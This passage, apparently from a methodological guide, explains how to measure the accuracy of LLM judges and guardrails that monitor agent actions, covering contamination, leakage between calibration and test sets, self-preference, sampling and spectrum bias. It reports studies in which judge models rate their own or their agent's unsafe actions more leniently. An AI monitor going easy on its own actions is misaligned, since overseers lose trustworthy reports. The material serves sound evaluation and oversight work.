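A much larger drop appears among guardrail models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points.

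Some of these drops reflect a different mix of prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. A model that calls almost everything harmless will lose accuracy on such a set even if it recognises new harmful prompts as well as old ones. Young's totals allow a rough correction, assuming each model did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

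| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts classified correctly, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts classified correctly, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but it detected only slightly fewer of the new harmful prompts than of the public ones, because it detected few of either. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain about as large as before.

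Contamination could explain those drops. If Qwen3Guard's training data included the public prompts, testing it on them was much like scoring a judge on its own calibration set. But Young also designed the new prompts to be less openly harmful than the public ones, so a model trained on neither set would probably have missed more of the new ones too. The new prompts may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model could fail on them even if they are no harder in themselves and it was never trained on the public ones.

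Each of these explanations would account for a high score on the public prompts and a low one on the new prompts. The two sets differ in difficulty and style as well as in whether they were already public, so comparing them can't show how much each cause contributes. New prompts written by the same method as a public collection would keep difficulty and style roughly constant, so any remaining drop would point to contamination. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination, and gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 new prompts. The 57-point gap is good evidence that a public benchmark score may not carry over to different prompts, but it isn't an estimate of how much tuning inflates a score.

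### Large test sets that many people reused

Tests of this kind on image classifiers suggest that reusing a test set does not always inflate scores badly. ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and for almost a decade researchers compared classifiers on the same 50,000 validation images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) assembled 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They did the same for CIFAR-10 with 2,000 new images. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

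These falls look like overfitting, but Recht and colleagues conclude that they mostly have another cause. They split the difference between a classifier's error on the old test set S and on the new one S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_D and L_D′ are the classifier's error rates on the populations the old and new images came from. The first difference is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on the old test set made the classifier's error look too low. The second arises if the new population is harder, and the third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point at 95% confidence, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

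To tell the other two causes apart, they compared many classifiers from different years. If reusing the test images had inflated scores, the adaptivity gap should be larger for later classifiers, because the field had made more choices using those images by then. Later classifiers would then lead earlier ones by less on the new test set, but their lead grew slightly. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. When the new test set included only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. This comparison of classifiers could miss inflation that affected them all equally, but it is hard to see why AlexNet would have gained as much from reuse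 as its successors.

The result makes Young's drops harder to attribute to contamination. If scores can fall 11 points by accident even when careful researchers follow the original procedure, prompts designed to be different could cause a far larger drop without any contamination.

The same decomposition applies to the running example, where sensitivity fell from 0.92 on the actions used for tuning to 0.80 on the fresh ones. With 50 unsafe actions in each set, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07 from sampling alone. A team with only these two figures couldn't tell whether its edits had overfitted, the fresh actions were harder or it had been unlucky. It should still report 0.80, because it didn't use the fresh actions to choose its edits.

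Competitions on Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, offer a broader test. Each submission gets a public score on one part of the test data, which participants can see, and a private score on another part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in over a hundred competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of the site's data, also found that public and private scores generally moved in parallel, although both could vary considerably.

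### Why a few hundred labels are different

These findings depend heavily on the size of the test sets, so they are not a reason for a team to keep tuning and testing its judge on the same 200 actions. With 50,000 test images, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. The highest-scoring of a thousand equally good and independent classifiers would look only about 0.6 points better than it is. In the earlier example with 50 unsafe actions, the highest-scoring of just twenty prompts looked about 11 points better than it was.

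Candidate judges also differ less in quality than the ImageNet classifiers in Recht and colleagues' comparison. Those classifiers ranged from roughly 20% to 83% accuracy, so chance differences of a fraction of a point rarely changed their order. Two versions of a judge's prompt may differ by two or three points in true sensitivity, which is less than the noise in a score based on 50 cases.

Kaggle participants see only a score for the public part of the test data, not its correct labels. A team calibrating a judge reads the labelled mistakes before editing the prompt, so it can put far more information about particular cases into the judge than a competitor could extract from a few hundred scores.

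Evidence on small test sets is less reassuring. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) identified a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting of the leaderboard when the sample is small. The Ladder is meant to limit overfitting by updating a participant's public score only when a submission clearly improves on their previous best. The organisers of ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning puzzles, have acknowledged a similar risk. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores by 2024 on one private set of 100 tasks. Competitors never saw the tasks, but each score gave them a little information about which changes worked on that set.

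## How should labelled data be divided so that nothing leaks?

Information can pass between the calibration set and the test set even when they are in separate files, through a copied example, a shared scenario or a person who has seen both. The test score will then overstate the judge's accuracy on new actions. Self-evaluation leakage covers both this case and the cruder one of reporting accuracy on the calibration set itself.

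*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews from 17 fields that found leakage in a total of 294 papers. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, by a wide margin. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared. The errors they describe include training and test data that aren't fully separated, inputs that a model wouldn't have in real use, and test cases that depend on the training cases. All of these can also affect a judge of agent behaviour.

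### How information crosses a split

Test data leaks most directly through the prompt, as when a team runs its judge on the test set, finds that it passed an unsafe upload, and pastes that upload into the prompt as a worked example. Jackson and Khan of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, warn developers of agents against taking prompt examples from evaluation failures and against any edit meant to fix a particular test case. They see no contamination risk in replacing the underlying model with a stronger one. That is reasonable for a single planned upgrade, but a team that tries five models on the test set and keeps the best is using the test set to choose its model.

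Near-copies are harder to notice. Agent Security Bench (ASB), a public benchmark of attacks on agents, combines 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions to make 2,040 cases. If someone split these cases in half at random, tuned a judge on one half and tested it on the other, no case would appear in both halves. But every task and instruction in the test half would almost certainly also appear in the tuning half, so little in the test half would be new.

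Relabelling after the split can also bias the labels towards the judge's verdicts. Suppose the reviewers in the running example reread only the ten unsafe test actions that the judge missed, and decide that four of them were safe. The judge now catches 40 of 46 unsafe actions, so its measured sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.87 even though the judge hasn't changed. Some of the new labels may be right, but the reviewers haven't looked for mistakes among the actions where they agreed with the judge. A fairer review would mix disagreements with a random sample of agreements and hide the judge's verdicts from the reviewers.

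Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *PrivacyAlign* when collecting human labels on whether agents' messages leaked private information. Annotators had to submit their labels and an explanation before they saw an AI-written comparison of the two messages, and could then revise their answers. The comparison listed what each message contained but included no judgements.

A judge's underlying model may have been trained on the test cases. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail called Tri-Guard on tasks from four public collections, including HarmBench. A high score on HarmBench would therefore be weak evidence of how Tri-Guard performs on new tasks, and they tested it on the benchmarks ASB and AgentHarm instead. A team that adopts a ready-made model as its judge usually has no list of training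 sources to check.

Sun and colleagues also looked for test text in their training data. For six groups of text from the two benchmarks, they measured what share of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occurred in the training data. Short runs overlapped, as they do in almost any two English texts, but the overlap was 0% at ten words and at thirteen. This is good evidence that the training data contained no long passage from those six groups word for word.

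Such a check can't detect paraphrases, and GPT-5.4 had rewritten the training tasks, so a training task could match a test task in substance without sharing ten consecutive words with it. The six groups covered tasks and tool descriptions but not the templates that introduce an attacker's instruction, so the check couldn't show whether the training and test attacks were worded similarly. It would also miss short duplicates, because a six-word command has no run of ten words and could appear in both sets without adding to the measured overlap. The check therefore can't rule out leakage, though none of these gaps shows that Tri-Guard benefited from it.

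Using one model for several jobs can also cause leakage. In *PrivacyAlign*, three language models wrote the scenarios, wrote the agents' messages and decided which pairs of messages to keep. A pair reached the human annotators only if all three models agreed that at least one of its messages leaked something. A leak that one model missed could therefore enter the data only if the same pair contained another leak that all three had noticed. A judge built on any of these models would probably do better on this dataset than on ordinary messages, because the selection removed many of the leaks it would miss. People supplied the final labels, which reduces the problem. If one model had written, labelled and judged the cases, high agreement would show mainly that the model was consistent with itself.

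### Judges that receive an answer with each case

The judge's input can also contain part of the answer. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 275 professional tasks with an unsafe element, such as writing a legal memorandum that plays down a client's violations. Each task's creators described what safe and unsafe responses would look like. The judge, GPT-5-mini, receives both descriptions, the risk category and the harm the task could lead to, along with the agent's actions.

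In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) designed a similar judge for agents that operate a desktop computer. The users' requests are harmless, and the danger appears only as the agent works, for instance when a document it is forwarding turns out to contain passwords. For 250 of the 300 tasks, GPT-4o judges the run using a note that specifies which actions would count as harm in that task. Its verdicts agreed closely with independent expert labels, with a weighted kappa of 0.945 for one agent and 0.864 for another.

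This is a sensible way to score a fixed benchmark. But nobody writes such notes in advance for a working agent's actions, so a judge that guards an agent has to identify the danger itself. The kappa of 0.945 was measured with the notes, and GPT-4o's agreement could be much lower without them. A general policy in the prompt doesn't cause this problem, because the judge will have the same policy when it assesses a new action.

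Tamber and colleagues measured how much case-specific human annotations help LLM judges. Four judges decided whether each of 60 messages leaked private information, and the researchers compared the verdicts with their own careful labels. The mean kappa was 0.45 when the judges saw no annotations, 0.54 when they saw annotations of another message written for the same request, and 0.59 when they also saw annotations of the message they were judging. The researchers consider 0.54 more representative of real use, since a new message has no annotations. The size of the effect is uncertain because the standard error of a single kappa is about 0.1 with only 60 messages, and GPT-5.5 did no better with all the annotations than with none.

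Judges also agree with one another more when they read the same notes. On a larger collection of messages, the mean kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 when all of them read the same annotations of other messages. Agreement with the researchers' labels rose only from 0.45 to 0.54. The two comparisons come from different samples, but they suggest that agreement among judges that read the same notes is a poor guide to their accuracy.

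### Self-preference

A judge may also favour actions or texts that its own model produced, even if the calibration and test sets share nothing. Because of this self-preference, a judge built on the same model as an agent may pass more of that agent's unsafe actions than of other agents' equally unsafe ones. A better split won't remove these errors, but a clean test set can reveal them if it includes the agent's own actions and the team reports sensitivity separately for each agent.

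Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's output may deserve a higher score. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that simple comparisons can mix bias with quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or code passes a test. They measured how often the judge marked failed criteria as met. Dividing this rate for the judge's own outputs by the average rate for outputs from unrelated models gives a ratio that equals 1 if there is no self-preference.

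On coding problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.83 for Qwen3-235B, whose confidence interval included 1. On instructions such as the one about commas, eleven of twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because its verdicts on code were 97% correct and the ratio becomes large when a judge makes few errors on other models' code. Part of the ratio may also arise because a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code misunderstands it again when grading, without any preference for its own work. That would be just as harmful in a safety judge. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

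Hiding which model wrote a text may do little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Showing the judges the models' names unexpectedly reduced this bias by about 8%.

In a related bias, a judge can favour models trained on text it generated. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small "student" models on text written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models compare the students. Their score measures how far a judge raises its own student's win rate above the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If the related judge gives a student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the score for that student is 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B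 as the student, the average score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the text generators, and to 2.8% when they came from older series of the same families. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero with either of two student models.

*SafePro* offers evidence against self-preference in a setting closer to agent safety. Zhou and colleagues had three models judge agents built on the same three models, and found no case in which self-preference led a judge to rate its own model's agent as safer than the others. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each judge called each agent's behaviour unsafe.

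| Judge | GPT-5-mini agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | Gemini 3 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6 | 22.3 | 67.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.8 | 28.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.5 | 23.7 | 68.0 |

All three judges put the agents in the same order, and Claude was the strictest judge of its own agent. GPT-5-mini was the most lenient judge of all three agents, including its own. The unsafe rate it gave was lower than the average of the other judges' rates by 5.1 percentage points for its own agent, 3.6 for Claude's and 1.5 for Gemini's. It was therefore about 2.5 points more lenient towards its own agent than towards the other two on average. That is seven tasks in 275, which could easily be chance. The check rules out a large bias but not one of a few points. It also compares the judges only with one another, and all three had the same criteria for each task.

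*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate an action as less risky when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when it appears in a new conversation. The effect is strongest for actions the model has just generated, so a test on stored examples from other sources can make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is. Merely telling the judge that the same model wrote the action has little effect. A team should therefore test the judge in the conversation format it will use in deployment, and preferably show it each action in a new conversation.

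### Splitting by scenario

Suppose a team has 200 labelled actions, ten from each of 20 templates. In one template, a user asks for a tidy-up and the agent deletes branches on a shared server. Its ten versions differ only in the names of branches and projects. The team randomly assigns 100 actions to calibration and 100 to testing. The chance that all ten versions of a given template end up in the same set is about 0.15%. All 20 templates will appear in both sets in about 97 of 100 such splits.

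Suppose the branches in that template all have names starting with "release/". The team reads the misses in the calibration half and adds the narrow rule from the earlier example, that deleting any such branch is unsafe. The rule will also correct the misses in the test half, so the test score will rise as if the judge had improved in general. If the judge catches 70% of unsafe actions in new scenarios, and narrow rules raise this to 95% within the templates they came from, measured sensitivity will be about 0.95 with the random split. It will be about 0.70 with a split that puts ten whole templates on each side, which is what the team can expect in new scenarios.

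How to split the data depends on what will be new when the judge is used. If it will be used on new sessions of the same agent, all actions from one session should stay on the same side of the split, because they share a user, a request and often a mistake. To claim that the judge works for a new agent or tool, the team has to keep all examples of that agent or tool out of calibration. When groups overlap, for instance because one session contains actions from two templates, the team can merge all the connected groups into one.

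ASB needs a stricter rule because each case combines a task with an attacker instruction. Splitting by task alone leaves all 40 instructions in both the calibration and test sets. To test on new tasks and new instructions, a team could reserve 10 tasks and 8 instructions. It would then have 80 test cases that combine the reserved tasks and instructions, and 1,312 calibration cases that use neither. The team would have to leave out the remaining 648 cases, which combine a reserved task with an unreserved instruction or the reverse.

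Published recipes for building judges often omit this step. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, a collection of instructions by the AI engineer Hamel Husain, includes one for validating judges. A copy of it, *Validate Evaluator*, recommends using 10 to 20% of the labels as a source of prompt examples, 40 to 45% for repeated testing during development and the same share for a final test. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 4 and Chapter 5 of the Course Reader* (2025), notes from a course on AI evaluation, gives almost the same proportions. The three roles are useful, but the recipe's code divides cases at random and balances only the labels, so versions of one template would end up in all three parts.

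A safer procedure for the 20 templates would be:

1. Find near-duplicates before splitting. Tamber and colleagues compared embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, and dropped scenarios whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.95. For agent actions, it is often better to keep similar cases in one group than to delete them. Two records may differ only in whether the user named the branches to be deleted, and a judge has to tell such cases apart.
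2. Assign whole groups to the three roles, for instance four templates for prompt examples, eight for development and eight for the test. Check that each part contains enough unsafe actions.
3. Have reviewers label the test cases under the written policy without seeing any verdict from the judge, and lock the labels.
4. Edit the judge using only the first two parts. Then freeze the prompt, the exact model version, the threshold and the context that the judge will receive. *Validate Evaluator* advises pinning the version because providers update models without notice.
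5. Write down which error rates the team will report, run the test once and report them whatever they are.

If the result is disappointing, *Validate Evaluator* recommends returning to the editing stage with new development data. The team will also need a new test set.

### When there are too few labels to set any aside

With eight test templates and perhaps 20 unsafe actions among them, the final estimate will be very uncertain. Nested cross-validation uses every label for testing, but never tests a judge on labels used to build it. The team divides the 20 templates into five groups of four. It sets one group aside, builds a judge from the other 16 templates and runs it once on the group it set aside, then repeats this for the other four groups. Each of the 200 actions then has a verdict from a judge built without that action's template, so the team can calculate sensitivity from all 50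 unsafe actions.

"Nested" means that the team makes its choices within the 16 templates. Suppose it wants to choose among three settings for a program that rewrites prompts. It divides the 16 templates into four smaller groups. For each setting, it runs the program on three of the groups and scores the resulting judge on the fourth, repeating this until each group has been used for scoring once. It then runs the program with the best average setting on all 16 templates, and opens the outer group only after that. Cawley and Talbot insist on repeating the whole selection for each outer group, because choosing the setting once on all the data would let every outer group influence the choice. In this example, the program runs 65 times, 13 times for each of the five outer groups.

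The team needs far fewer new verdicts if it is only choosing among prompts that it wrote in advance. Judging 200 actions with each of 20 prompts takes 4,000 verdicts, which the team can store and reuse in every round.

Nested cross-validation works only if nothing learned in one round carries over to the next. A program can meet this condition, but a person who has read the misses in one round will remember them in the next. The resulting score also measures the procedure for building a judge rather than any single judge, because the five rounds may produce five different prompts. The team would normally run the procedure once more on all 20 templates and deploy the judge it produces. That judge will probably perform slightly better than the estimate, since it uses more data, but it has not been tested directly. A small test of it on untouched data is still worth running if the team is deciding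 whether to let an agent run unattended.

### When a test set has to serve more than once

New labels are expensive, so some teams will reuse the same test set. How much harm this does depends on how much each result reveals. The earlier limit ε quantifies this if K counts every judge that the results might lead to. Suppose a colleague keeps the 50 unsafe test actions hidden and tells the team only whether each version of the judge passed a fixed standard. Over five versions, the answers can lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different judges, so the limit is 0.27, compared with 0.19 for a single judge. If the colleague instead reports the exact number of actions caught, there are 51 possible answers each time and almost seven million possible judges, and the limit rises to 0.44.

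The competition scoring rule mentioned earlier, introduced in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), applies the same principle. For example, the score might be the judge's sensitivity, with a step of 0.05. The first version catches 38 of the 50 unsafe actions, or 0.76, which the keeper of the test set rounds to 0.75 and publishes. The second version scores 0.80, which isn't more than one step above 0.75, so the keeper publishes 0.75 again. The third scores 0.84, which is more than one step above 0.75, so the keeper publishes 0.85. From most submissions, developers therefore learn only that the new version was not clearly better than the best so far.

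The Ladder's guaranteed error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes about eight times as many cases. With 50 unsafe cases, a step of 0.05 is smaller than the standard error of 0.057, so the keeper would often publish improvements that were due to chance.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to query a test set many times while revealing very little about it. For each new version of the judge, the keeper of the test set compares the judge's scores on the calibration and test sets, adding a little random noise to the comparison. If the scores are close, the keeper returns the calibration score, and the team learns only that it held up. If they differ by more than a threshold, the keeper returns the test score with noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy test scores, the test set can no longer be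 used.

They tested the method on artificial data with 10,000 features, none related to the labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An analyst who repeatedly used an ordinary test set of 10,000 examples to choose features got an apparent accuracy of about 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. The threshold was 0.04, or eight standard errors for that test set. With 50 unsafe actions and a sensitivity of 0.80, eight standard errors come to 0.45, so a keeper who used that threshold would never report the fall from 0.92 to 0.80 in the running example. The method suits organisations with thousands of labelled cases, and most teams that calibrate a judge would do better to use their 50 unsafe actions once.

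An outside organisation can hold the test set so that the team can't read the cases or run extra tests. The team hands over its frozen judge, and the holder runs it and returns either the agreed error rates or just a pass or fail. The holder should limit and log the runs because of the risk described for the ARC Prize. It also has to label its cases under the same policy as the team. If the judge runs on a model provider's servers, the provider receives the text of every test case, so the holder needs an agreement that the provider won't keep it or train on it. The test set also needs new scenarios, because if the holder wrote its cases from the same 20 public templates as the team, the score would be too high even if the team had never seen the cases.

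## What makes a corpus representative of the behaviour to be judged?

An untouched test set can still give a misleading error rate if its actions differ from those the judge will evaluate in use. In the running example, a quarter of the test actions were unsafe, while only 1% of the agent's ordinary actions might be. The reviewers may also have collected the unsafe actions that were easiest to find, and the judge may catch those more often than other unsafe actions.

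### The target population

For a claim about the coding agent, the target population could be every action that the current version takes in the company's repositories over the next three months. Those actions haven't happened yet, so the team has to sample recent ones and assume that little will change. The table lists what the corpus should match, with an example of how each match can fail.

| Feature | Example of a mismatch |
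|---|---|
| Agents | The labelled actions come from an older agent that made cruder mistakes |
| Tasks | The corpus contains only bug fixes, but the agent also migrates databases |
| Tools | The corpus contains only shell commands, but the agent can now send email |
| Length | Test runs have ten steps and real ones have hundreds |
| User instructions | Test users state every condition, while real users write "clean this up" |
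| Judge's input | The labelled records include tool results that the deployed judge never receives |
| Period | The labels predate a change of policy or a new kind of attack |

A judge's test score can be irrelevant if the test gives it different input from what it receives in use. The records in *ATBench* include the agent's reasoning and the tools' responses, which Claude Code's judge never receives, so a score on *ATBench* would not measure how well that judge works.

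Length can matter just as much. Li and colleagues report separate results for trajectories in which the agent received a long web page as raw HTML. ShieldAgent, a model trained to guard agents, recognised 82% of all the unsafe trajectories and Llama 3.1-8B recognised 98%, but neither got any of the long-page ones right. GPT-5.4 got them all right. Llama 3.1-8B flags almost everything else, so it probably scored zero for a technical reason, such as the page exceeding its input limit. A corpus without long pages would have hidden this failure, and so would leaving out every case for which the judge returned no usable verdict. Begg and McNeil (1988) list the omission of uninterpretable results among the biases in evaluations of radiological tests.

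### Representative and diverse samples

A corpus is representative if each kind of case occurs in the same proportion as in the target population, or if the analyst knows the weights that would restore those proportions. It is diverse if every relevant kind of case occurs at least once. A random sample is representative on average, but it may contain very few cases that matter for safety. If 1% of actions are unsafe, 200 random actions include two unsafe ones on average, and about 13% of such samples include none. A team would have to label about 5,000 random actions to find 50 unsafe ones.

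Violations in real data can be even rarer. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT for replies that broke rules against flattery, claims to have emotions and similar behaviour. Three increasingly capable judges narrowed the opening messages of 1.4 million English conversations to 1,047 candidates, fewer than one in a thousand. The true rate of violations may be higher, because the search covered only small talk and each judge could discard violations by mistake.

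Teams therefore add unsafe cases to their corpora, which distorts the mix of actions. Stratified sampling lets a team include more unsafe cases and still correct for this distortion. The team sorts the agent's actions into groups, or strata, by a feature it can see without labelling them, such as the type of command. It then draws a random sample from each stratum, taking a larger share where it expects more unsafe actions. In the analysis, it weights each labelled action by one divided by that action's chance of selection.

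Suppose the agent took 10,000 actions last month, and a text filter finds 500 that delete data or send it outside the company. The team labels half of these and a tenth of the other 9,500.

| Stratum | Actions | Labelled | Weight | Unsafe | Unsafe and flagged | Safe | Safe but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and uploads | 500 | 250 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 220 | 77 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 950 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 946 | 44 |

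The estimated number of unsafe actions is 30 × 2 + 4 × 10 = 100. The judge flagged an estimated 30 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 80 of them, so its sensitivity is 0.80. In general,

sensitivity = Σ w_i f_i / Σ w_i

where both sums run over the labelled unsafe actions, w_i is the weight of action i, and f_i is 1 if the judge flagged it and 0 if not. The same formula applied to the safe actions gives the false-positive rate, here 594 / 9,900 = 0.06. If the team ignored the weights, it would report a sensitivity of 32/34, or 0.94. It would also put the base rate at 2.8% instead of 1%, and the precision at 0.21 instead of 0.12.

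Weights correct the mix but don't remove chance error. Each of the four unsafe actions from the larger stratum stands for 10 of the estimated 100, so a different verdict on one would change sensitivity by ten percentage points.

The method also requires every action in the population to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If an engineer adds a memorable failure from last year or writes a new one, that case was not selected with a known chance, so the team cannot give it a valid weight. The team can still tune the judge on that case, or test the judge on a set of such cases and report the result separately.

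### Labelling only what the judge flagged

Reviewers looking for unsafe actions will naturally start with those the judge has flagged. This causes verification bias if the analysis ignores that a case's chance of being labelled depends on the judge's verdict. Begg and McNeil include such incomplete verification in their list of biases.

Suppose reviewers label all 674 actions that the judge flagged last month, and a random twentieth of the 9,326 that it passed.

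| | All actions: unsafe | All actions: safe | Labelled: unsafe | Labelled: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 594 | 80 | 594 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,306 | 1 | 465 |

Among the labelled actions, the judge appears to have caught 80 of 81 unsafe ones, a sensitivity of 0.99. Its specificity appears to be 465/1,059, or 0.44. The true values are 0.80 and 0.94, and the team can recover them by giving a weight of 20 to each labelled action that the judge passed. If reviewers label only flagged actions, weighting can't correct the sensitivity estimate, because every unsafe action in the data is one the judge caught and the measured sensitivity is always 1.00. Such an audit can measure precision, but not how many unsafe actions the judge misses.

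*EUDAIMONIA* has the same limitation as a source of test cases for judges. Qwen3-VL-8B, the weakest of the three judges, filtered the messages first, and only those it kept went on to the stronger two. The missed messages hardly matter for Huang and colleagues' purpose, which was to collect prompts for testing chat models. But a new judge tested on the collection would be given few violations subtle enough for Qwen3-VL-8B to miss. After the filtering, the researchers had no examples of ChatGPT breaking the rule against suggesting a new communication channel without being asked. ChatGPT may never have done this in the conversations they searched, or the filters may have missed it.

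### Clear cases and near-misses

Medical researchers have known for decades that a test can perform well in a study and badly in a clinic. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests had proved worthless after initial optimism. One reason they found was the narrow range of patients, both with and without the disease, included in studies, which could make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. One of their two examples was the test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours produce.

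Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how this effect arises using conditions that vary by degree, such as high blood sugar. A small measurement error changes the diagnosis only for people close to the diagnostic cutoff, so the same test makes more errors in a sample that contains more borderline people.

They illustrate the consequences with an invented test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the study's figures and a 50% chance using those for the general population. Both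 calculations use the correct base rate. Likewise, adjusting a judge's precision for the base rate is not enough if its sensitivity and specificity were measured on easy cases.

Two large analyses of published evaluations measured the effect in real tests. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, both compared studies by their diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the two error rates into one number:

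DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

The judge in the running example has an odds ratio of 4 × 15.7, or about 63. In the earlier analysis, of 218 evaluations, those that compared patients with a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those that used a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). In the later analysis, of 487 studies, the corresponding figure was 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies had that design and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. Tripling the example judge's odds ratio would be like raising its sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.92 without changing its specificity. These figures come from medical tests and can't be applied directly to language models, but the same mechanism should operate wherever some cases are harder to classify than others.

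The earlier analysis also found that odds ratios were 2.2 times as high when researchers had used different reference tests to check positive and negative results. A team does something similar if experts label the flagged actions and a cheaper model labels the rest.

Some biases don't change the odds ratio. In the verification example, it is about 63 with both the true and the distorted figures, because the apparent rise in sensitivity cancels the apparent fall in specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* suggests that such opposing effects may explain why the two analyses found no clear effect for some biases.

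Studies with separate groups report such high accuracy partly because researchers pick clear examples for each group. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such samples often contain patients whose condition is more obvious than in practice. The equivalent for an LLM judge is a corpus of blatant violations and routine work, such as one agent wiping a production database and another reading a file.

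Suppose the team in the stratified example had taken its unsafe cases only from deletions and uploads, and its safe cases only from the other actions. The judge flagged all 30 of those unsafe cases and 44 of the 946 safe ones, so the team would report a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.95. The team wouldn't learn that the judge missed half of the unsafe cases among the other actions, or that it flagged 35% of safe deletions and uploads.

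Many of those safe deletions and uploads are near-misses, which resemble violations but differ in some detail that makes them acceptable, such as the user having named the exact branches to delete. A corpus needs near-misses because, without them, a judge that flags every deletion looks excellent.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, found this weakness in judges of written answers. They gave language models questions about health, finance and other high-stakes subjects, along with documents that were sometimes misleading. Three Qwen2.5 models then rated how dangerous the answers were. People labelled 194 of the answers, 15% of them as dangerous.

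| Judge | Answers rated dangerous | False-positive rate | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41% | 38% | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 50% | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32% | 24% | 0.38 |

The judges' main mistake was to flag answers that described a danger but refused to recommend the harmful course. The false-positive rates cover all safe answers, so they don't measure the share of these refusals that the judges flagged. The published figures imply sensitivities of about 58%, 83% and 77%. The largest model therefore produced half as many false alarms as the 7B model and missed only slightly more of the dangerous answers.

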